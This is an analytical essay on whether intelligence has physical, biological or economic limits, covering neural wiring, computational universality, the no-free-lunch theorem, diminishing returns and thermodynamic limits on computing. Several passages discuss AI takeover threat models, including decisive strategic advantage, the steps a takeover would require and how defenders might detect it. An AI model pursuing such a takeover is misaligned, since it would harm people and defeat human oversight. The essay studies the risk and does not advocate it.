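If 90% of a job can be split among processors, 1,000 processors finish it only 9.9 times faster than one, and no number of them can finish it 10 times faster. Sotala adds that extra processors can often solve a larger problem in the same time, even when they can't finish the original one much sooner.

Bostrom answers that digital groups would avoid much of what holds human groups back. Members of a company want different things, spend years in training and have to explain things to one another in words. Copies of one program could share a goal and exchange memories as files. They would probably also share their blind spots, whereas human groups benefit from members with different knowledge and approaches. *Superintelligence 5* replies that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. That would help if the system could generate the variety,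 which might be difficult for a thousand identical copies.

### Why the limit may not need to be close

People who hold this view think a machine could be dangerous even if it fell far short of the limit. Safety depends on how capable the machine is compared with the people who might have to stop it. If physics allowed a mind a billion times more capable than a person, a machine with a millionth of that capability would still be 1,000 times more capable than anyone trying to restrain it.

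Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that a strong lead in only one or two respects might give an AI a decisive advantage. They expect any rapid cycle of self-improvement to run into physical limits eventually, but not necessarily soon. Their definition of superintelligence, which *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes, leaves out problems where people can't be substantially outdone. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, but that wouldn't make them any safer from a superintelligence.

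They cite the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brains as the people they conquered, as evidence that modest advantages can be enough. The conquest does show that dominance doesn't require a superior mind, but it is poor evidence for what a lead in thinking achieves by itself, because smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population and tens of thousands of local allies fought on the Spanish side. Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven and lists among the open questions whether a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with people's, would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That would depend on how far the AI could out-think people, what it could control, and how early people noticed.

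## The view that human minds are at or near a limit

Some writers doubt that any mind could be much more intelligent than people, and they have better reasons than the fact that intelligence is finite. The most concrete reasons come from the study of nerve cells.

### What holds back a brain of neurons

Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that our species has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence". He estimates that a brain organized like a primate's would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimeters and become less efficient beyond that size. This is two to three times the volume of a human brain, so his estimate leaves some room above the human level.

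The main obstacle to a bigger brain is wiring. If each of U units had its own line to every other unit, the number of lines would be:

C = U(U − 1)

If every unit were linked to every other, ten units would need 90 lines and 1,000 units would need 999,000. Real brains avoid this by linking each unit to only a small fraction of the others. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, which is enough for a signal to get from one module to another in about two steps. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. White matter, which consists of long nerve fibers, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of ours, and in Hofman's model it makes up about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimeter brain. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a comparison of primate brains across a 350-fold range of sizes, also finds that larger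 brains have fewer connections for their size and longer communication paths.

Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. A neuron's signals travel along a fiber called an axon, and they travel faster if the axon is thicker. But according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Suppose a brain doubles in every dimension, making it eight times as large, and signals must still cross it in the same time. They would have to travel twice as fast, which at this rate would require axons four times as thick. Each axon would then be twice as long, with 16 times the cross-section, and would fill 32 times the space in a brain only eight times as large. Myelin, the fatty insulation around many long axons, speeds up signals with less thickening, but it takes up space too.

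Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they are too noisy. A neuron produces its signals with ion channels, protein valves that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Heat can jolt a channel open or shut. A stiffer channel would resist the jolts but would take more energy to open. Neurons instead use many loose channels, so that the random openings and closings average out. A very thin axon has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a false signal.

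The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometers across. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. The exact limit is uncertain, since *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* puts the lower limit for reliable signals at 80 to 100 nanometers. Very small neural compartments also lack room for the mitochondria needed to power their signals, according to calculations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*.

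Hofman thinks heat and food supply would not by themselves limit the size of the human brain until it was at least ten times as large as it is now, because the heart and blood vessels could evolve to keep up. This claim is about what a body could eventually support, though, and our ancestors still had to find enough to eat.

All this is good reason to think brains can't improve much by enlarging or shrinking their present parts. Little of it applies to machines. The minimum width of an axon doesn't limit them, and an optical fiber doesn't have to be thick to carry signals fast. Transistors do face a similar trade-off between noise and energy, but at different sizes and speeds, and the Landauer limit applies to any computer that erases information.

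Even among brains, a limit for one design need not hold for another. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, and a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, so a scientist who had measured only rodents could have concluded that no animal would ever have a brain like ours. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas and his colleagues found in 2007 that most primate neurons hardly grow with brain size, which is how a human brain fits about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms.

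The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth gives a different reason to think that brains have little room to improve. Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but he says that their circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation have the same basic arrangement. This suggests that evolution has come close to the best way to arrange neurons for those tasks. However, evolution had to work with the neurons these animals inherited, which another neurobiologist, Heinrich Reichert, compares to building a battleship out of modified airplane parts.

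If slow wiring limits intelligence, faster wiring ought to help. Two studies from 2009 found that people whose brain areas communicate more directly tend to have higher IQs or better working memory. One of them tested only 29 people, and neither shows that the wiring causes the difference. But the stronger the evidence that wiring limits brains, the more a machine might gain from better wiring. Laughlin himself doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects additional resources to improve it by less and less.

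### Can people understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that better hardware would not let a machine understand anything that people can't. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers" and compares them to other systems that became universal in a single jump. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, and Roman numerals eventually run out of symbols. But ten digits whose value depends on their position can express any whole number, so no other system can express more. Computers made a similar jump. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory.

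His argument about minds runs roughly as follows:

1. Thinking is a kind of computation, and a universal computer can do any computation that physics allows, given enough time and memory.
2. People can create explanations, and nothing confines this ability to particular subjects.
3. Another mind could therefore surpass people only in speed and memory.
4. People can add speed and memory by using tools.

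Deutsch also thinks that if other minds could explain the world but people never could, that world would be no different for us from one with supernatural beings in it.

The argument relies mostly on its second step, which the theory of computation does not prove. A laptop is a general-purpose computer, but it cannot produce explanations without the right program. A person with a pencil could in principle carry out every step of a program for a mind much cleverer than their own and still not understand the result. So the claim depends on the human mind's own "program", and Deutsch accepts that nobody yet knows how human creativity works. The comparison with numerals has the same gap. Ten digits can express every whole number, but people had to invent fractions to express a half.

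In Deutsch's favor, people have kept inventing such extensions. Negative numbers and quantum mechanics were once unknown to everyone, and students now learn both. Nobody has given an example of something that can be explained but not understood by people, although it is hard to see how we would recognize one.

Even if Deutsch is right, the differences in speed and memory that he allows for can matter a great deal. Towell imagines a problem with 500 variables, of which a person can consider about seven at once. Examining every set of seven, about 1.5 million billion in all, would take 47 million years at one per second, while a machine that examined a billion per second would finish in 17 days. Shortcuts would help both, but the person would need far better ones to finish as quickly.

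Kelly makes the related point on his blog, The Technium, that all computation is equivalent only if we ignore time and the limits of memory, and that in the real world time can decide who lives or dies. He uses this to argue that silicon will not think the way people do, but it also weakens any comfort we might take from Deutsch, because understanding an opponent's plan is little protection if we understand it only after it has succeeded.

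The reply that people can use fast tools themselves is sound as long as the tools do what their owners want. But a person who can't follow how a tool reached its answer has to trust the answer or check it another way. People can check a predicted protein shape in a laboratory, for example, while a 20-year economic plan is much harder to check before someone acts on it.

### Many dimensions

Deutsch thinks that human minds are universal, while Kelly thinks that no mind is general-purpose and that ours is a very specific type, which evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. These premises are nearly opposite, but both lead people to doubt that machines will surpass us in any deep sense.

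Kelly argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities and that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He challenges anyone to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla on a single scale of intelligence. He grants that machines will exceed us "in many dimensions", but says that no single machine will be better than us at everything we do. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent, saying that machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, yet after 200 years no single machine beats an average human at every physical task.

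His prediction of uneven abilities has held up well. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and to make surprising errors even where it excels. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with the help of the company's AI. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun objected to calling this superintelligence because most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours and machines still can't fully match them. One critic replied that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training.

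The unevenness of machines' abilities doesn't show that they will stay below ours in any particular field. Suppose there are 20 independent mental abilities, and a new machine has an even chance of beating people at each. Its chance of beating them at all 20 is about one in a million. If engineers raise its chance at each ability to 99%, its chance of winning at all 20 rises to 82%. The number of abilities matters much less than how good a machine can get at each one.

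Kelly answers that a mind can't be good at everything, because every design involves trade-offs. *Intelligence is not Artificial* describes Hoel's evolutionary version of this argument, in which a mutation that fits an organism better to one environment makes it less fit for others. Trade-offs are real, but they apply to designs with the same resources and technology. A phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera of the same year, but it takes better ones than early digital cameras and calculates faster than the desktop computers of the 1980s. A general-purpose machine could likewise lose to specialized machines in every field and still beat people in all of them. Human abilities also don't trade off against one another in any simple way. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others.

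Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* takes the objection further. It criticizes researchers for comparing AI models to preschoolers and high-school students as though school grades were equal steps along a line, and argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence "comes in quantities". This is a fair criticism of forecasts that extend such a line. But if intelligence has no single scale, humans can't be at the top of one. Anyone who rejects the scale has to argue about particular abilities, such as designing a virus or persuading a voter, and find the limit for each.

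### The no free lunch theorem

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet used the "no free lunch" theorem to argue against general intelligence. He summarized the theorem as showing that no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. Imagine two search procedures, a and b, each looking for a high value of some unknown function f. Each tries m different options, and d is the list of values it finds. For any two procedures and any list:

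Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), summed over all possible functions f

Each procedure may do better on some functions, but their results are the same on average over all of them.

For example, suppose every sequence of coin flips is equally likely. After two heads in a row, the third flip is as likely to be heads as tails, because HHH is as likely as HHT. No method can be expected to guess the next flip correctly more than half the time, even after a thousand heads in a row.

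Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that it applies to our world. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he points out that the real universe is highly ordered. A coin that has come up heads a thousand times will probably do so again, and an electron has the same charge on the Moon as on Earth. In a world like this, some methods of prediction work in many more situations than others.

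He arranges four predictors from the least general to the most. The first always gives heads a probability of 73%, whatever it observes. The second follows Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that the coin has some fixed bias but starts with no opinion about what it is. After M heads and N tails, the rule is:

P(heads next) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives tails a 50% chance. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a one in six chance. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate for heads will be close to 73% after a couple of hundred flips, and it works just as well for any other bias.

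The third predictor is a person, who can also notice patterns in the order of the flips, such as HTTHTTHTT. The fourth is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that predicts using every program that could have produced the data. It gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n) and discards programs once they conflict with the data. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simple worlds in the same way.

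Suppose that each predictor always guesses whichever side it thinks likelier. In the long run, its share of correct guesses would be:

| | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTT repeated | Hidden pattern from a short program | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 73% rule | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Attentive person | 73% | 93% | Nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |
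| Solomonoff induction | 73% | 93% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The hidden pattern in the fourth column has equal numbers of heads and tails and looks random to a person. Solomonoff induction would still find it. If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, the method can make at most 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−100) and keeps it because it never conflicts with the data. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the total weight, which starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−100).

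Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument from the "no free lunch" theorem. If the theorem ruled out a mind more general than ours, it would also rule out our being more general than an octopus, but we are more general, as walking on the Moon shows. The last row of the table also shows that a predictor more general than a person is mathematically possible. It doesn't show that anyone could build one, because no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly. Nor does the series of predictors show how close a real machine could come with realistic amounts of time and data.

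### Bodies and cultures

Chollet's other main argument in the essay, which does not depend on the theorem, is that a mind works only as part of a larger system of body, environment and culture. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days. A clever person raised alone in the jungle would never learn to read, let alone do physics. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does. Otherwise, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional control over their circumstances.

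Yudkowsky agrees that every mind needs some experience, but says we can't infer from this how much it needs. An AI might need three days to learn to use an octopus's body, which would hardly matter. A human child's need for company also doesn't show that all minds must have it. Children in the past nearly always grew up among other people, so brains that could do without company would have had no evolutionary advantage.

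He also argues that human geniuses don't show what a better brain could do, because they have nearly the same brain as everyone else. If a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and their children would usually lose the combination. Evolution therefore builds complex abilities out of genes that nearly everyone shares. Einstein had a better version of the usual brain, so we can learn little from his life about a mind with a different one. Similarly, the smartest chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to what people could achieve.

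Yudkowsky is less convincing when he suggests that machines might learn to reason much as the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without studying human play. The rules of Go are short and exact, so a computer can generate as many practice games as it needs, but nobody can write down the rules of a living cell or a national election that way. In such subjects a machine would need records of what people have learned, as well as new observations, and to that extent Chollet is right.

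But machines can take in far more of those records than any person can. Developers now train language models on trillions of words. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 19,000 years to read one trillion. This is consistent with Chollet's claim that minds depend on culture. His conclusion that a better brain would add little is harder to defend, since a single machine can draw on so much more of the culture.

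### A limit on efficiency

Chollet's later work allows comparisons that his 2017 essay seemed to rule out. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) calls for a definition of intelligence that lets researchers compare two systems with each other and with humans. Chollet now treats intelligence as a ratio with an upper bound, and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder. According to Towell, he also thinks that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall from external tools.

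The evidence for placing people near that bound is that they learn from very few examples. Towell cites human scores of about 85% on ARC, where each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, and much lower scores for AI systems. Those AI scores are out of date. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 97.5% on the first version of the test. This doesn't refute Chollet, because the model had learned from vastly more data than any person, which lowers its intelligence as measured by his ratio.

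To measure how close people are to the best possible learner, researchers would need to compare them with that optimum, not just with current AI systems. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a test that comes closer to this by basing its assessment of AI models on optimal inference instead of questions designed around people. Towell adds that people may be near-optimal only at the kinds of problem their ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a small group, and poor at problems with hundreds of interacting parts.

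Chollet does not expect machines to stay below the human level. According to The Decoder, his company, Ndea, aims to create AI systems as flexible and inventive as human programmers and use them to speed up science. Even if no mind could learn much more efficiently than people do, a machine could still achieve more by learning from far more data.

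## The view that more intelligence would bring less and less

A high limit on intelligence would matter little if extra intelligence stopped producing results long before anyone reached the limit. Several writers expect something like this. They accept that machines may come to think much better than people, but point out that results also depend on experiments, equipment and people's consent. On this view, each increase in a system's intelligence adds less to what it achieves in the world than the one before. These gains are called the *returns to intelligence*.

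Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows the idea from economics. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, notes that an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it runs out of planes. He lists five things that might run short in the same way when intelligence is plentiful:

- *Speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
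- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Some systems are so chaotic that far more computing power would extend predictions only slightly.
- *People.* Laws, habits and fears hold back inventions that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- *Physical laws.* The speed of light and the Landauer limit hold however intelligent a system is.

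A simple formula shows how such shortages limit the returns. Suppose T is the amount of thinking that goes into a project and P is the amount of everything else, such as laboratories and materials, with both set at 1 today. If the project needs both, its output might be:

output = 2 / (1/T + 1/P)

Ten times as much thinking raises the output from 1 to about 1.8, and a thousand times as much raises it to just under the ceiling of 2. But if P also rises tenfold, the ceiling rises to 20. The gain from more thinking therefore depends heavily on how much P limits results, and on whether better thinking can increase P.

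### Experiments that take time

On The Technium, Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He says nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations are useful, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and checking them against reality takes real time.

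This is a good argument against instant progress, which is Kelly's main target, and he agrees that AI will speed up discovery significantly. But the argument doesn't establish how large the speedup would be, because a better thinker can need fewer experiments as well as less time between them. Suppose researchers need six trials, one after another, to find a treatment, and each trial takes two years, followed by a year of analysis. The project takes 18 years. Instant analysis would cut that to 12. If better choices also reduced the number of trials to two, the project would take four years.

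Leaving things out of a model can also be an advantage. Amodei points out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, did much better than decades of careful physics modeling, and it didn't simulate every atom. However, it learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, so Kelly could also cite it as evidence for his own view.

### Plans for the distant future

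In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman think the benefit of more intelligence depends on how far ahead a job requires someone to look. They expect AI engineers to be much more useful than AI chief executives. Other people can test a bridge design or a piece of software as soon as it is ready, but they need ten years to find out whether a ten-year company strategy worked. Events that far ahead are so hard to predict that a brilliant planner may do little better than someone using rules of thumb.

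Barak and Edelman apply this view to the fear that an AI system could take over the world. They argue that a takeover would require planning over years and around many people, and that the system's opponents would have powerful AI tools of their own, with only short-term goals such as finding security holes. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI company would have an insurmountable advantage.

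Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, or about three standard deviations above average.

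The same data also suggests that intelligence has some value in leadership. Chief executives of larger companies had scored higher, at about 0.4 standard deviations above average for companies with 10 to 24 employees and about 0.6 for those with 25 to 249. Companies also want leaders with experience, energy and social skill, and few people in the top 0.1% for intelligence will have all of these. We also can't infer much about a machine far outside the human range from differences among Swedish men.

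Barak and Edelman add that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A chess program can go back to any position and try again, but a company can't rerun the last decade. This is an obstacle to one way of training machines. However, human leaders don't learn by rerunning decades either, and a machine could also learn from shorter tasks and from history.

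One reader replied that an AI needs to find only one elaborate plan that gives it a large advantage, so the essay would have to rule out every such plan. The essay doesn't have to rule them all out, because a winning plan is of little use to an AI that can't identify it in advance.

A better reply is that small advantages add up, even for someone who can't see far ahead. Suppose two rivals compete over many separate decisions of equal importance, and one has a 51% chance of winning each. After 1,000 decisions, that rival has about a 73% chance of being ahead. After 10,000, the chance is about 98%. A casino makes money in the same way without predicting any particular spin of a roulette wheel. This calculation assumes that no single loss is fatal, but in war or business one bad decision can end the contest.

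### Tools, knowledge and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They consider "intelligence" a slippery concept (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025) and separate it into capability and power, which is the ability to change the world. In a summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Velikov explains their view that people today are already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors, because they have far more tools and knowledge, though much the same brains.

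Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more earlier work, not because he was smarter. They also note that the world economy has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution without any improvement in the human brain.

These comparisons show that tools and knowledge can add enormously to what people achieve, but not that a better brain would add little. Chimpanzees in a laboratory are surrounded by human tools and can use hardly any of them. An AI system that could read the scientific literature and operate the equipment would also have much of this accumulated power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising it, but that prediction about control doesn't follow from the history of tools.

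Their evidence on the speed of adoption is stronger. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Electrifying a factory brought little benefit until owners redesigned the whole building around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. AI adoption also looked modest at first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan adds in a set of slides that most office work now depends on the internet, yet the effect on productivity has been small.

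The need for safety slows adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

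All this is good evidence that benefits arrive late, but it doesn't show that they are limited. Factories eventually gained a great deal from electricity. The delay also came from people having to reorganize their work, and a machine that could do the whole job might require less reorganization than one that does part of it.

### Research that gets harder

Inventions also tend to take more and more effort. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but those that remain are warier and live in deeper water. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was below one, though stricter safety rules probably explain part of the fall. The productivity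 of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014.

Chips nevertheless kept improving at about the same pace, because the industry put in far more research effort. Thorstad says that ideas become harder to find because the problems get harder, not because the researchers get worse, so replacing human researchers with machines would not prevent it. I agree, but machines might supply the extra effort. A company that could afford to run a million copies of a good researcher could easily make up for an 18-fold fall in productivity, at least until it ran short of something else, such as chips or laboratory space.

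Scientific results can also help produce further results, and Barak wrote in 2017 that science has been accelerating for this reason. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers. How far better tools make up for harder problems may differ from field to field.

Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. For chess and Go, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points on the usual rating scale multiply a player's odds by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. The number of transistors on leading chips is a better example. It grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would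 say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is therefore compatible with machines that are moderately more intelligent than people, which could still be dangerous.

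### A ceiling without a physical limit

Progress could also stop with no physical limit near, as in Chalmers's series of shrinking gains from one generation of machines to the next:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Progress stalls because each machine is only slightly better at design than the one before. No law of nature causes the stall, so a new idea or a new source of data could restart progress.

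The level at which they stall depends enormously on how quickly the gains shrink:

| Each gain as a share of the one before | First three gains | Final level compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.21 times |
| 90% | 10%, 9%, 8.1% | 2.65 times |
| 99% | 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% | About 17,000 times |
| 100% | 10%, 10%, 10% | No ceiling |

Gains shrink in each of the first three rows, but the ceiling in the third row is so high that diminishing returns would be little reassurance. Someone who expects diminishing returns to keep machines near the human level has to argue that the gains shrink fast.

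Nobody has measured which row fits AI research. Chalmers thinks that a 10% improvement would, if anything, lead to a further gain of more than 10%, citing his comparison of Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. One example can't establish a trend over many generations. But Thorstad's evidence doesn't settle the question either, because it measures how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, not how much better each generation of machines would be at design.

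### Exam results and real work

A machine's test scores can also overstate what it adds to real work. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam for lawyers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, which a model can recall, while preparing a legal filing takes judgment and has no single right answer. They describe the same gap in programming, where AI did very well on self-contained problems but seemed to have only a modest effect on real software engineering. Studies of professionals who worked with AI generally found a benefit in many occupations, but it was typically modest.

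These findings date from 2025 or earlier, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. The benefits may have been modest because those systems were weak, rather than because more intelligence brings little benefit. A better test would be to give weaker and stronger models the same jobs and check whether the results improve as fast as the models do.

### Ways around the bottlenecks

Amodei expects very large effects despite his list of limiting factors, because he thinks intelligence can gradually find ways around most of them. Researchers could replace some animal experiments with tests on cells, build a bigger particle accelerator to get missing data, or help regulators run faster clinical trials. He considers only the laws of physics to be absolute limits. He guesses that millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could achieve 50 to 100 years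 of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering cells, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind CRISPR, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei therefore thinks better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. He very much doubts that they could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and not all of them will work the first time.

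CRISPR is a good example of an advance that was possible before anyone thought of it. But it is easy to pick out such ideas afterwards, and harder to count the ones that seemed equally promising but failed when people tried them. Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. Still, his estimate shows that someone can believe in diminishing returns and also expect enormous changes.

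A commenter on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei underestimates what still smarter machines could do, and doesn't see how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are impossible to speed up or avoid. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims certainty, but it doesn't show that a way around the bottlenecks exists.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) examines more directly whether a huge supply of capable workers would be enough for rapid technological change. It responds to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks superhuman AI systems might develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Her prediction depends on AI systems improving very quickly once they do all AI research, which Epoch AI considers quite plausible. It also depends on those systems being able to build the technology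 that fast, and almost nobody has studied how hard that would be.

The research institute proposes choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would take to build it. It knows of only one public attempt, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labor and found that its capacity could double in weeks. If that is right, the amount of physical equipment could grow quickly too, which would raise P in the formula above, and the ceiling with it. But the estimate assumes the robots already exist, and building the first large workforce of them might be the slow part.

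Such calculations have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that including the failures might make the record look much worse.

### Harm may need less than progress

A new medicine has to be safe and effective, win approval and reach patients, while a weapon has to do none of these things, so the delays that hold back useful inventions may offer less protection against harmful ones. A hospital's caution about new software, for example, doesn't restrain an attacker who doesn't care about safety. Amodei notes that the human constraints he describes assume an AI system that doesn't want to break laws or hurt people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that the level of AI that makes him worry about civilization is the same one he described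 in his optimistic essay.

Harmful plans face bottlenecks too. Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might require steps such as setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and secretly building laboratories. Each of these takes time and gives people a chance to discover the plan, and defenders could use AI to look for it. Diminishing returns should therefore offer more protection against a plan with many slow physical steps than against an attack carried out entirely on computers.

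## What physics allows a computer to do

Amodei considers the laws of physics the only absolute limit on what intelligence can achieve. Those laws apply to every computer, because every computer is a physical object that uses energy, gives off heat, takes up space and sends signals between its parts. Physicists can therefore estimate the most a computer could do, even if they don't know how future engineers will build it.

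### The heat from an erased bit

The Landauer limit follows from the rule that the basic laws of physics never destroy information. If we knew the exact state of every particle in a sealed box, we could in principle work out what the state was a minute earlier. Two different starting states can therefore never lead to the same final state.

Erasing a bit seems to break this rule, because it sets a memory cell to 0 whether the cell held 0 or 1 before. The information has to go somewhere else, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains the limit in this way. The steps are:

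1. Before the erasure, the cell could be in either of two states. Afterwards it can be in only one.
2. No information disappears, so the surroundings must end up with at least twice as many possible states as before.
3. The entropy of the surroundings is k ln W, where W is the number of possible states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree. Doubling W adds k ln 2.
4. Adding entropy to surroundings at absolute temperature T takes heat equal to T times the added entropy.

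This gives the limit:

heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature (310 K), erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The energy in one food calorie would cover more than a million billion billion erasures. In 2012, physicists in Lyon and their colleagues stored a bit in the position of a microscopic glass bead and erased it. The more slowly they erased it, the closer the heat released came to the theoretical minimum, kT ln 2.

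A colder computer can release less heat when it erases a bit, but on Earth this saves no energy overall. Even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy keeping the computer cold as the lower temperature saves.

### Energy and speed

Each step of a computation also takes time, and the shortest possible time depends on the computer's energy. In quantum mechanics, each energy level of a system oscillates at its own frequency, and higher levels oscillate faster. A bit has flipped only when a measurement could reliably distinguish the new state from the old one, which requires the oscillations to move far enough out of step. This takes longer in a system with little energy because it has only slow oscillations.

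Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin calculated the shortest time in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, and an appendix to *Spacetime foam* (2008) repeats their proof in a few lines. Let S be the overlap between the starting state and the state after time t. It is 1 at the start and 0 once the two states are fully distinguishable. If the system has energy Eₙ with probability pₙ, and its lowest possible energy is 0, the real part of the overlap is:

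Re S = Σ pₙ cos(2πEₙt/h)

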